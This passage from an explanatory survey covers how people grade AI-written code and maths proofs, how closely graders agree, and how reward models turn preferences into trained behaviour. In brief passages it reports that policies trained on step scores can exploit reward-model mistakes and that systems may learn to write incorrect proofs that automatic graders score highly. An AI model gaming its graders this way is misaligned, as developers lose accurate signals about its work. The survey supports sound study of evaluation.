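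The researchers didn't train a new assistant on the improved verdicts because it would have been expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better policy, but warned that critics could introduce consistent biases of their own. Most of the code was short, and they didn't test bugs spread across many lines or files.

### Assisted review since 2024

Since CriticGPT, automated review has moved from grading into everyday software work. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from OpenAI, argues that AI systems now write more code than people can thoroughly check. In a talk of the same title, Trębacz (2025), who also worked on CriticGPT, reported that a model reviewed every pull request (a proposed change to a shared codebase) inside OpenAI. More than 80% of developers' reactions to its reviews were positive. The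 model did much better when it could see the whole codebase instead of only the change. The positive reactions show that developers found the reviews useful, but not how many bugs the model missed.

Trębacz also named over-reliance on the reviewer as a new risk, and there is experimental evidence for this. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 developers reviewed code, some starting from a review by ChatGPT. Those who did kept 89% of the issues it had raised and mostly looked at the parts of the code it had pointed to. They found no more high-severity issues than developers working alone. According to the summary in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), a test of newer code review agents, they found more low-severity issues but didn't save time or feel more confident.

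This differs from OpenAI's finding that critiques help people catch more bugs, but the experiment used an ordinary chatbot, not a model trained to write critiques. It still suggests that a grader with a critique may stop looking for anything the critique leaves out. Graders who rely on the same critic would also tend to miss the same bugs, so they would agree more often without becoming more accurate.

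*Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) tested two review tools with developers at WirelessCar, a Swedish company. One gave them a finished review at the start, and the other answered questions when asked. The developers generally preferred the finished review, but this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

Models have also become better judges of code. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* (Cihan, 2025) found that, even with a description of the problem, GPT-4o correctly judged whether AI-written code worked only 68.5% of the time, and Gemini 2.0 Flash 63.9%. Both models are now well out of date. For *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark of difficult software tasks, newer models and a second engineer each marked the same criteria as a reference engineer. The models agreed with the reference engineer 85–86% of the time, and the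 second engineer did so 85% of the time.

The models differed more when they had to pick the better of two attempts. Gemini 4 Argon agreed with the reference engineer on 14 of 15 pairs, while GPT-6 Astra agreed on only 9. The comparison covers only five tasks. When all the model graders agreed, both engineers saw the shared verdict before giving their own, which probably raised agreement overall.

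### Working code that maintainers reject

Tests can show that a function returns the right output for the inputs they cover, but not whether the code belongs in a particular project, where other people will have to read, extend and repair it for years. In open-source software, maintainers decide this when they review each pull request and choose whether to merge it into the official code.

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has twice compared test results with this kind of judgement. In its *Research Update* (2025), METR had an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' developers an average of 1.3 hours. The agent could not see the tests, and its code passed all of them on 38% of attempts. The researchers then reviewed 15 of its pull requests and decided that none could be merged without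 further work.

Four of the 15 had passed every test. The researchers found that all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one had an error in its main function that the project's tests had missed. They estimated that fixing each one would take 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time the original developers had needed for the whole task.

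In one case, the agent wrote a function for cutting out part of a text without splitting an emoji. It passed all 26 of the project's tests and did the same thing as the human version. But it was longer, included unnecessary checks and didn't use a function the project already had for counting characters. The tests didn't detect any of these differences.

The sample was small, and the reviewers were METR's own staff. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) addressed both problems. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark made from real issues in open-source Python projects. An issue counts as solved if the fix passes the project's tests. METR recruited four active maintainers from three of these projects to review 296 AI-written fixes from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a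 model had written each fix.

To measure how strict the maintainers were, METR also had them review 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already merged, and they accepted 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models scored an average of 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the automated tests. About half of the fixes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

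The difference also affects estimates of how long a task the models can complete. METR estimated the task length, measured in human working time, at which each model succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes when the code was graded by tests but only 8 minutes when it was graded by maintainers. These estimates are rough because most SWE-bench tasks are of similar length, but METR considers the large gap between them well supported.

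Maintainers rejected some fixes because they didn't solve the problem or broke other parts of the project, so the tests had not fully checked correctness. They rejected others that worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Maintainers accepted fixes from Claude 4 Opus barely more often than those from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of Opus's rejected fixes passed the tests and failed only on code quality. A developer looking only at test results would have seen a much larger improvement than maintainers did.

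METR doesn't claim that the models can't write acceptable code. The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally be able to respond to feedback. METR expects that better instructions would fix many of the quality problems. The maintainers also couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks. The newest model in the study came out in 2025, so later ones may do better.

The 68% figure also shows how much maintainers can disagree. The projects had already merged all 47 fixes, yet experienced maintainers of the same projects would have sent back nearly a third of them. Standards may have changed since the original decisions, and reviewing an old issue is harder without the discussion that surrounded it. But the maintainers rated the human fixes as about 90% of the way to being acceptable on average, so they seem to have disagreed mostly about whether good code was good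 enough to merge.

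## How do graders check the steps of a mathematical argument?

Graders can run a program to see whether it works, but they have to read a mathematical argument to check its steps. If they check only the final answer, they miss mistakes that happen to give the right result. For example, a student asked for the area under the curve y = x² from x = 0 to x = 3 might give the curve's height at x = 3 instead, and both are 9.

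### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Even when a language model reaches the right answer, its solution is more likely to contain a wrong step if the problem is hard. *ProcessBench* (2024) found wrong steps in 3.5%, 18.8%, 32.2% and 51.8% of correctly answered solutions across four sets of problems, with the higher figures on the harder problems.

*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the olympiad problems that Google DeepMind uses to test its models. The problem asks for every strictly increasing function g that takes all real values and satisfies g(g(x)) = g(x) + 20x. OpenAI's o3 tried functions of the form ax + b, found that only g(x) = 5x works, and gave it as the unique solution. The answer is correct, but o3 did not rule out functions that aren't straight lines. Its solution would get full marks if checked only against an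 answer key, but few or none from an olympiad grader.

Some models are much more prone than others to reaching correct answers without valid proofs. Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues found in *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) that o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did about equally well on the final answers to recent competition problems. When graders also required a valid proof, Gemini's accuracy fell by 8% and o3's by almost 30%. Only 59.5% of o3's answers came with a correct proof. Newer models have since replaced both, but a developer who looked only at final answers would have thought o3 and Gemini equally good.

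Developers can give a reward model feedback on the final result alone, called outcome supervision, or on each step of the reasoning, called process supervision. Outcome supervision takes little work, because a program can compare an answer with the key, but it would reward o3's argument about g in full. It also gives little information about failed solutions, because marking a twenty-line solution wrong leaves the reward model to infer which line is faulty. On a hard problem, where most attempts go wrong somewhere, marking one more attempt wrong adds very little information. Process supervision identifies the faulty line, but somebody has to read the solution to find it.

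### Labelling one step at a time

The best-known comparison of the two methods comes from OpenAI. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had a version of GPT-4 write solutions to MATH, a collection of school competition problems, with one step per line. Graders then labelled each step positive, neutral or negative.

A neutral step was correct, reasonable in context and easy to verify, but didn't bring the solution any closer. A positive step met the same conditions and also made progress. All other steps were negative, which by this definition includes a correct step that skips a long calculation. Graders could also use the neutral label for doubtful cases, such as a step that was technically valid but a poor idea, and the researchers could decide later how to count them. Counting neutral steps as negative instead of positive lowered the main result by less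 than one percentage point.

One of the problems asks for the greatest common factor of 200,000 and 20!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20. GPT-4 restated the problem, then suggested breaking both numbers into prime factors. The grader labelled both steps neutral. In the third step, GPT-4 wrote that 200,000 is 2⁹ × 5⁴, when it is 2⁶ × 5⁵. The grader labelled this step negative and stopped, having spent less than five minutes on the task. The other thirteen steps contained no new mistakes, but they led to an answer of 320,000, which can't be a factor of 200,000 because it is larger.

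Lightman and colleagues had graders stop at the first mistake so that they could compare outcome and process supervision fairly. For a correct solution, both methods give the same information, that every step is right. For a wrong one, both show that there is a mistake, and process supervision also shows where it is. Labels on later steps would have given process supervision a further advantage. Stopping early also limited the graders' work, because a grader without an answer key has to find the first mistake anyway to know that a solution is wrong. Graders also didn't have to decide whether a step that follows correctly from a false one should count as correct.

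The researchers showed graders the right final answer but not a worked solution, to avoid steering them towards one method. Before the main phase, each grader labelled 30 test questions and had to match the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time. The researchers also included unannounced test questions during the work and removed graders whose quality slipped too far. These checks show that graders met a minimum standard, but they don't measure how often graders agreed with each other.

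The graders produced over a million labels. After removing test questions and unfinished work, the researchers published PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

The researchers generated many solutions to each problem, scored them with the latest process reward model (a reward model that scores each step), and gave graders the highest-scoring solutions that had reached a wrong answer. The reward model must have misjudged at least one step in each of these. Labels on obvious mistakes would have improved the model little, because it could probably detect those mistakes already. The researchers retrained the model on the new labels and repeated the process ten times.

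To test this strategy cheaply, they used a large reward model in place of the graders in a smaller experiment. Choosing solutions at random took about 2.6 times as many labels to reach the same performance as choosing convincing wrong ones. Retraining between rounds was unstable and didn't help. Repeating the full project with people to check this would have cost too much.

As a side effect, graders seldom saw solutions like o3's, with a right answer and a bad argument, because a program had already screened out nearly all the right answers. The reward model had to learn to recognise bad reasoning mostly from solutions that ended in a wrong answer.

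### From step scores to a solution score

The process reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct. Lightman and colleagues scored each solution by multiplying these probabilities, which estimates the probability that every step is correct. Here are two solutions to the area question, with invented scores.

| Step | Faulty solution | Score | Sound solution | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
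| 1 | The area is the integral of x² from 0 to 3. | 0.98 | The area is the integral of x² from 0 to 3. | 0.98 |
| 2 | To integrate a power of x, add one to the exponent and divide by the new exponent. | 0.97 | To integrate a power of x, add one to the exponent and divide by the new exponent. | 0.97 |
| 3 | So x² integrates to x³. | 0.10 | So x² integrates to x³/3. | 0.96 |
| 4 | This is 27 at x = 3 and 0 at x = 0. | 0.90 | This is 9 at x = 3 and 0 at x = 0. | 0.97 |
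| 5 | The area is 27 − 0 = 27. | 0.90 | The area is 9 − 0 = 9. | 0.96 |
| Product | | about 0.08 | | about 0.85 |

Steps 4 and 5 of the faulty solution get high scores because they follow correctly from step 3. Averaging the step scores would obscure the mistake, giving the faulty solution 0.77 and the sound one 0.97. Multiplying them gives the whole solution a low score if even one step is bad, which is how mathematicians treat an argument.

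Multiplying the step scores creates a slight bias against long solutions. Five steps that each score 0.97 give a product of 0.86, but twenty such steps give 0.54, even if all of them are correct. The researchers also tried using the lowest step score, which avoids this problem, and got almost the same results.

A reward model trained this way can still miss mistakes. In one solution, GPT-4 counted only half the ways two people could swap balls of the same colour, and in another it wrote that a sequence repeats every 12 terms when it repeats every 10. The process reward model accepted both.

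### What the step labels achieved

Lightman and colleagues tested their reward models by best-of-N, in which the generating model writes many solutions to a problem and the reward model chooses one. They generated 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems kept out of training. The process reward model chose a solution with the right final answer for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for an outcome reward model trained only on whether final answers were right. Majority voting, which takes the most common answer among the 1,860 solutions, gave the right answer for 69.6%.

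The process reward model's advantage over the outcome reward model grew with the number of solutions to choose from. On the easiest problems, the outcome reward model got slightly worse with more solutions, presumably because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the model scores highly.

The outcome model's 72.4% doesn't represent human judgement, because a program labelled its training solutions by checking their answers. The program labelled about ten times as many solutions as the graders did, and these were ordinary solutions rather than convincing wrong ones. For a fairer comparison, the researchers trained small reward models on identical solutions, again using the large process reward model in place of graders. Process supervision still did clearly better. Outcome labels from the large model also worked better than labels from an answer key, because the large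 model could reject some solutions that reached the right answer by bad reasoning.

The process reward model also did best on 234 questions from recent American exams, all released after GPT-4's training data was collected. This time each method had 100 solutions to choose from.

| Exam | Questions | Process reward model | Outcome reward model | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
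| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 (maths competitions) | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

The graders had labelled only maths solutions, so the gains in chemistry and physics suggest that the reward model had learned something about sound calculation in general. The exams are short, though, and a single question in AP Calculus is worth more than two percentage points.

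Lightman and colleagues tested step feedback as a way to choose among solutions. They deliberately did not use reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote the solutions, so they couldn't say whether step feedback would make a model more accurate. An earlier comparison on primary-school problems had found that outcome and process supervision gave similar results. Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference from their own results to their much larger set of step labels.

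The results are also old. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and Luong and colleagues reported in 2025 that MATH was close to saturation, meaning the best models solve nearly all of its problems. A score of 78% would no longer be impressive even with one attempt at each problem, and this one took 1,860.

### Step labels since 2023

People now supply a smaller share of step labels, and *PRO-Step* (2026) describes how later projects produced them automatically. Usually, a model continues a solution many times from a given step, and the step's score is the share of attempts that reach the known answer. This is much cheaper than paying graders, but it brings back part of the weakness of outcome supervision, because a wrong step can score well if the model often recovers from it or reaches the right answer by luck. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) mentions a more recent alternative, which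 trains step checkers using formal verification tools (programs that check logic mechanically). It adds that the correctness of a single step is less clear-cut when a model carries out a task in the world than when it does maths.

*VeriGate* (2026) warns that a policy trained directly on step scores can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, so developers cannot safely use these scores as the main reward.

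Human graders still build the tests for such systems. For *LSR-Ben* (2026), a logic and science test, three graders independently looked for the first wrong step in each solution and recorded the type of error and why it was wrong. If they disagreed, each saw the others' labels and reasons before reconsidering. This probably catches many oversights, but agreement reached this way is weak evidence of how often the graders would have agreed on their own.

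Contractors may also do a more demanding version of the job. In *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, circe, who trains language models, describes a friend's maths work for Outlier, a subsidiary of Scale AI. The friend wrote problems with a single final answer for a model to solve. If the model's reasoning went wrong, he marked the first incorrect line and wrote a correct replacement. The model continued from there, and usually needed three or four corrections to reach a sound solution. Other mathematicians on the platform had to approve every problem and answer. He earned nothing if the model solved a problem too quickly, so he had a financial reason to look for problems it would get wrong.

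This is a second-hand account of one person's work, and it can't show how common the arrangement is. OpenAI had tried something similar at the start of the PRM800K project, when graders could write their own step if all the model's suggestions were bad. Many solutions became long runs of reasonable steps that made no progress, and the researchers soon switched to labelling finished solutions.

### What a grader looks for in a proof

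Many olympiad problems state the conclusion and ask for a proof, so the grader has no final answer to check. The grader has to judge whether each step follows from the earlier ones, and whether the steps together prove everything the problem asks for.

A common fault is a missing case, as when o3's argument covered only straight lines. Models also tend to generalize from a few small examples without proving that the pattern always holds.

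A proof can also be circular. Suppose the task is to prove that if n² is even, then n is even. A model might write that because n² is even, n² = (2k)² for some whole number k, so n = 2k if n is positive. The algebra is fine, but writing n² as the square of an even number already assumes that n is even.

Some steps don't follow from the ones before them. In one of Luong and colleagues' examples, a model showed that x ≥ y and x ≥ z, and concluded that y ≥ z. That conclusion is false when x = 5, y = 2 and z = 4. The mistake was hidden among fourth roots and products of four variables, and Google's automatic grader missed it. The human grader gave the solution 0 out of 7.

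Graders find it hardest to judge how much explanation is enough, because every proof leaves something out. Dekoninck and colleagues gave their graders written rules. A proof could still count as correct if it had a small, easily fixed calculation error, missed an easily settled edge case, or skipped a step that needed little thought. It was incorrect if it presented a difficult step as trivial, left out heavy algebra, extended a pattern without proving it, or cited an obscure or non-existent theorem. Proofs could cite any theorem with its own Wikipedia article. The researchers had told the models not to skip steps, so graders were to assume that a model didn't know how to do any step it skipped.

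A proof can be written confidently and still be wrong. Only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions contained a statement that the model couldn't solve the problem, and nearly all of those came from o3. When Gemini 2.5 Pro got stuck, it tended to cite a geometry problem from the 2004 olympiad shortlist, often in solutions to problems that had nothing to do with geometry. A grader who assumed that the citation was relevant might have missed the gap in the proof.

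### Marking schemes

Olympiads mark each problem from 0 to 7. *Remarks on English* (Chen, 2020), a guide to writing proofs, explains what the scores usually mean. A solved problem earns 7, a tiny slip that the contestant could have repaired reduces the score to 6, and a small gap away from the main argument reduces it to 5. A contestant who hasn't solved the problem gets 2 for a lot of genuine progress, 1 for significant progress, and 0 for special cases and busy work. Graders give no points for length, though Chen admits that style affects scores in practice.

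The gap between 2 and 5 points is deliberate, because half a proof is usually worth much less than half the marks. Under traditional marking schemes, a contestant who proved one half of a two-part problem might get only 2 points, while one who proved both halves got 7, according to *Against exploitable rubrics*, a post on Chen's blog (vEnhance, 2024).

Competition organisers also write a scheme for each problem, listing the partial results that earn points. The US Ersatz Math Olympiad publishes its schemes every year (Chen, 2025, *Guidance for problem captains*). Luong and colleagues note that a scheme usually covers the one or two most common approaches, and that few solutions fall outside it. Most solutions score either 5 to 7 points or 0 to 2, so graders mainly have to decide whether the student solved the problem.

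When a solution falls outside the scheme, the grader has to judge its value from scratch. Luong and colleagues describe a model that solved a geometry problem by an unexpected route. The proof depended on a main lemma, or intermediate result, that was false as written because it left out a condition. With the condition added, the lemma was easy to prove and the rest of the argument worked. The human grader gave the solution 6. Google's automatic grader detected that the lemma was false and gave the solution 0.

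A verdict of right or wrong would group a partly correct proof with either perfect proofs or hopeless ones. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) therefore had experts mark model-written proofs for 145 competition problems on a 0–7 scale. Luong and colleagues also prefer this scale, for another reason: whether a claim has enough justification is partly subjective, and a disagreement about it might change the score by only one point but reverse a verdict of right or wrong.

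### How closely proof graders agree

Even so, the best evidence on how often graders agree comes from verdicts of right or wrong. Dekoninck and colleagues recruited 13 graders who had competed at the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the final stages of selection for it. The graders judged 5,062 proofs by six language models and found about 43% of them correct. A second grader independently judged about 10% of the proofs, and the two verdicts matched 90.4% of the time.

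If the graders in this sample also marked 43% of proofs correct, they would agree 51% of the time by chance, and Cohen's kappa would be about 0.80. That is nearly twice the kappa for the graders who compared AI-written research reports, although comparing two reports is a different task from judging one proof. Dekoninck and colleagues estimated that each grader was wrong about 5% of the time, assuming the graders' errors were independent.

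The real error rate is probably higher. Graders usually disagreed because one had overlooked an error, and sometimes both will have overlooked the same one. Graders could also decline to judge a proof that was too convoluted or outside their expertise, which may have kept some of the most contentious cases out of the figures. After the first few hundred proofs, they saw a list of possible problems compiled by o4-mini, which could have led two graders to notice and miss the same things. The researchers found no significant change in how often graders agreed with o4-mini's own verdicts after the list was introduced.

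These causes of disagreement differ from those in ordinary preference data, where Zhang and colleagues found that graders mostly disagreed because they wanted different things. A grader who overlooks an error in a proof will usually accept that the proof fails once someone points it out. A second grader is therefore more useful for proofs than for essays, because the two can often settle their disagreement by looking at the disputed line.

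Agreement on finer scores is less well documented. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), researchers planted errors in correct solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, each meant to lose a particular number of points. Two experts independently marked the 48 altered solutions, and their scores were within one point of each other on 85% of them. The other 15% received scores at least two points apart, even though the problems had detailed marking schemes. Luong and colleagues published 1,000 model-written solutions with expert scores and wrote that olympiad scores are "typically quite consistent across graders", but gave no figure.

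Knowing who wrote a proof might also sway a grader. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), models attempted the same olympiad problems, and the researchers removed the models' names before marking. They could not fully do this for several models added later.

Experts are still needed to grade proofs, even with automatic graders. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) used olympiad medallists and mathematicians alongside an automatic grader, because automatic scores can be less accurate on AI-written proofs. The researchers treated any divergence between the human and automatic grades as a possible sign that the system had learned to write incorrect proofs that the automatic grader would score highly.

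Professional mathematicians don't always agree on whether a proof is valid. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 research mathematicians to judge one argument in undergraduate calculus and found substantial disagreement. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument, which suggests that the two groups had different standards, not just that some had missed an error.

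Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, found strong consensus among mathematicians on typical proofs that used standard methods, but disagreement over controversial kinds of inference, such as relying on a picture. The mathematicians also knew that colleagues might not share their judgement in those cases. Olympiad graders agree closely partly because a marking scheme, or a page of rules like Dekoninck and colleagues', settles many such questions for them. Most problems in the Open Proof Corpus come from high-school competitions, so its agreement rate may not carry over to research-level proofs, which have no marking scheme.

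## How does a reward model turn agreement into reinforced behaviour?

Once graders have judged enough answers, training makes the gap between two answers' reward scores reflect how much the graders agreed on which was better. Reinforcement learning then uses that gap to change how often the policy gives each answer.

### From verdicts to scores

Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into a ranking. If answer A has the score r(A) and answer B has the score r(B), the predicted probability that a grader prefers A is:

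P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This is the logistic function of the score difference, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to every score would not change the probabilities. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) uses the inverse form, in which the logarithm of the odds that A wins equals r(A) − r(B).

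Training adjusts the reward model to make the graders' actual verdicts as probable as possible. For each preference pair, the loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) is:

loss = −log P(preferred answer beats the other)

If the two answers have equal scores, the loss is about 0.69. It falls towards zero as the preferred answer's lead grows. If the other answer leads by 3, the loss is about 3, so a confident mistake produces a much larger loss than an uncertain one.

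Suppose a share p of graders prefer 9 to 27 as the answer to the area question. Let d be the lead of 9 over 27, and P the probability that the formula assigns to that lead. The average loss over many graders is:

average loss = −p log P − (1 − p) log(1 − P)

As d increases, this loss changes at the rate P − p. It therefore stops falling when P = p, which means the reward model has learned to predict the graders' actual split. Solving for the lead gives:

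d = log(p / (1 − p))

If 95% of graders prefer the correct answer, its score is 2.94 higher than the wrong answer's. If 70% do, the lead is only 0.85, and an even split gives no lead. If only 20% prefer the correct answer, the wrong answer scores 1.39 higher.

### From scores to a new policy

Training aims to raise the average score of the policy's answers while keeping the policy close to the starting model, and these aims compete. Developers usually measure drift from the starting model with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they become more different. They multiply it by a number, β, that sets how strongly drift is penalised.

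If 9 and 27 are the only possible answers, the policy needs just one number, its probability q of answering 9. Let q₀ be that probability before training. The policy tries to maximise:

q × d − β × [q log(q / q₀) + (1 − q) log((1 − q) / (1 − q₀))]

At the maximum, a small change in q makes no difference. Setting the slope to zero gives:

log(q / (1 − q)) = log(q₀ / (1 − q₀)) + d / β

Or, more simply:

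new odds = old odds × exp(d / β)

When β is 1, exp(d) is p / (1 − p), so training multiplies the policy's odds by the graders' odds. Suppose the policy initially answers 9 in 30% of its attempts, so its odds are 3 to 7, or about 0.43. If 95% of graders prefer 9, their odds are 19 to 1. Training raises the policy's odds to 0.43 × 19, or about 8.1, so it now answers 9 about 89% of the time.

| Graders who prefer the correct answer | Score lead | Correct after training, β = 1 | Correct after training, β = 0.25 |
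|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.94 | 89% | over 99.9% |
| 70% | 0.85 | 50% | 93% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 39% | 68% |
| 50% | 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 20% | −1.39 | 10% | 0.2% |

A smaller β weakens the penalty, which makes optimisation stronger. With β at 0.25, graders who are right only 70% of the time produce a more accurate policy than graders who are right 95% of the time do with β at 1. Setting β to about 0.29 would match the latter's 89% accuracy. Stronger optimisation can make up for random disagreement, as long as most graders are right.

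Reducing β makes a shared error worse. If only 20% of graders prefer the correct answer, perhaps because the wrong one sounds more confident, reducing β from 1 to 0.25 takes the policy from giving the correct answer 10% of the time to almost never giving it. The developer could not detect this from inter-grader agreement, because graders who are usually wrong can agree as often as graders who are usually right.

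A developer cannot easily apply stronger optimisation only to the questions where graders were careless, because β normally applies to every question. Suppose the policy is equally likely to give a short correct solution or a long one, and 70% of graders prefer the long one. With β at 1, the policy gives the long solution 70% of the time. With β at 0.25, it does so 97% of the time, so the short solution almost disappears even though 30% of graders preferred it.

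### What the formulas leave out

The derivation assumes that a very large number of graders judge each pair. In practice a handful do, and developers often combine their verdicts into a single label that doesn't record whether the vote was close. If three graders are each right 70% of the time, independently, the majority prefers the wrong answer about 22% of the time.

The reward model therefore has to learn from many different questions at once, which can help. If graders miss a forgotten division in some integrals but notice it in most, the reward model can learn that forgetting to divide is bad, and the occasional wrong verdict matters less. But it could also learn that longer answers usually win, and apply that to questions where the longer answer is wrong. The formulas don't describe this generalisation, because they treat each answer's score as a separate number that training can set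 freely. They also describe a policy that has fully reached its optimum, whereas developers usually stop training after a limited number of steps.

The derivation predicts that contested pairs should have small score gaps. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training Bradley-Terry models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, the two datasets they had searched for causes of disagreement. On MultiPref pairs where no grader opposed the majority, a reward model trained on majority labels gave the preferred answer an average winning probability of 0.79. The models favoured one answer about as strongly on pairs that had divided the graders, even when trained on every individual verdict. Using small score gaps to identify contested pairs worked slightly worse than guessing at random.

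This is a serious problem for the idea that disagreement merely weakens the reward. Given a new question, a reward model has to predict from the text alone whether people would disagree about it, and ordinary reward models seem to be bad at this. Zhang and colleagues found that models that predict a spread of scores for each answer, instead of one number, were clearly better at identifying pairs of answers that graders disagreed about, and about as good at predicting which answer graders preferred.

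In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained language models to predict the share of people who would prefer one answer to another. They compared two ways of collecting about 50,000 verdicts: ten on each of 5,000 pairs of answers, or one on each of 50,000 pairs. The single verdicts produced predictions closer to the true shares, although the two sets of models were also trained with different methods, which may explain part of the difference. The verdicts came from Gemini 2.5 Flash playing randomly chosen characters, and people may divide differently. But the result fits the idea that a model can learn about disagreement from many pairs without seeing two verdicts on any of them.

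### Training on agreement and training on noise

In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) tested whether agreement makes a better reward model. They built four training sets of 2,000 summary pairs each from an existing collection of human judgements. One set had the highest agreement, one had the lowest, one had a range of agreement levels similar to the full collection's, and one was a random sample. They trained a reward model on each set and tested all four models on 1,267 other pairs.

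The reward model trained on low-agreement pairs was clearly the worst. The best one was trained on pairs from across the range of agreement levels, and it beat the one trained only on the highest-agreement pairs. Gooding and Mansoor suggest that people agree most easily when one summary is obviously worse, and that a reward model trained only on high-agreement pairs therefore learns only superficial differences.

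They also compared each reward model's scores with expert ratings of other summaries. The high-agreement model best tracked whether a summary was factually consistent with its source, with a rank correlation of 0.72, against 0.22 for the mixed model. The mixed model was better on coherence and relevance. So agreement may matter more to a developer who cares mainly about correctness, though this was an old, small experiment on summaries. Low-agreement pairs may have given poor results because graders made more mistakes on them, or because the two summaries were equally good, leaving little to learn.

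*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) found that the 20% of pairs with the weakest preferences made a reward model significantly worse. Reversing the labels on those pairs improved it, which suggests that many were mislabelled. But when the model was trained only on the strongest preferences, the loss quickly fell to zero and the model learned surface patterns, which suggests that a training set can be too easy as well as too noisy.

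Shen and colleagues added noise deliberately, reversing a random share of the verdicts in four public datasets and training reward models of different sizes on the results. They report that accuracy held up until 30–40% of the verdicts were reversed, which slightly overstates their results. With 30% reversed, the models kept at least 90% of their best accuracy in 13 of 16 combinations of model and dataset, but the worst combination kept only 79%.

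The Bradley-Terry formula explains why so much noise does so little damage. Suppose 95% of verdicts favour the correct answer, and someone reverses 30% of all verdicts at random. Then 68% still favour it. Its lead in score drops from 2.94 to 0.75, but accuracy tests only count which answer scores higher, so the result is the same. Shen and colleagues found this pattern, with the models' predicted probabilities moving towards 50% as they added noise.

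But the policy depends on the size of the lead, so a difference that the accuracy test misses would still affect it. In the worked example with β at 1, the noisy verdicts would raise the policy from 30% to only 48% correct, instead of 89%. A developer could make up most of the shortfall by reducing β, but that would also strengthen every other preference in the data.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found similar robustness with newer methods. Accuracy on RewardBench, a test of reward models, fell from 84.3% to 75.7% when half of the training labels were arbitrary, and to 53.2%, close to chance, when all of them were. If an arbitrary label is right half the time, making half the labels arbitrary is like reversing a quarter of them, so these results fit those of Shen and colleagues. Safety scores held up particularly well, which the researchers attribute to a clearer signal in safety preferences.

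Real disagreement is harder to deal with than random reversals because it is not spread evenly across prompts. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that graders disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts, so the errors concentrate in certain kinds of question. On a hard calculus problem, p might be 0.4 even if it is 0.95 on most others, and adding more easy questions would not necessarily correct that. The researchers also warn that training the policy amplifies the reward model's errors instead of averaging them out.

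Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found in *Artificial Hivemind* that existing reward models do worse where people disagree. They collected 25 ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended questions, such as a request for a metaphor about time. The reward models' scores matched the average human rating much less closely on answers that divided the graders, and also on answers of similar quality. These questions have no single right answer, so the study provides little evidence about maths, but it links disagreement with a less accurate reward.

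Accuracy on a fixed set of answers can also be misleading. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) trained reward models for simulated control tasks, some of them on mislabelled comparisons. Compared with the reward learned from clean data, the one learned from mislabelled data was closer to the true reward on the kind of behaviour seen in training, but further from it on the behaviour that the policies went on to produce. The tasks are simple and the study is old, but any policy that changes its answers to raise its score can move away from the answers that people judged.

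### The reward models trained on HelpSteer3

HelpSteer3 allows a more direct comparison between fields, because Wang and colleagues trained separate reward models on its general, STEM, code and multilingual pairs. Each model is Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, with an added layer that turns its internal representation of an answer into one score. They tested the models on RM-Bench, where a reward model has to pick the better of two answers and random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

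*Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes how RM-Bench's creators decided which answers were right. They used known answers for its 529 maths prompts and unit tests for its 228 code prompts. For its 129 chat prompts, they inserted factual errors into good answers from GPT-4o. The chat pairs therefore also have a right answer, and they measure how well a reward model detects false statements rather than whether it shares people's taste in conversation.

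| Verdicts used for training | Pairs in the dataset | Maths | Code | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, STEM and code (the "English" model) | 32,413 | 84.5% | 69.3% | 75.4% |
| General only | 18,638 | 79.8% | 63.1% | 71.9% |
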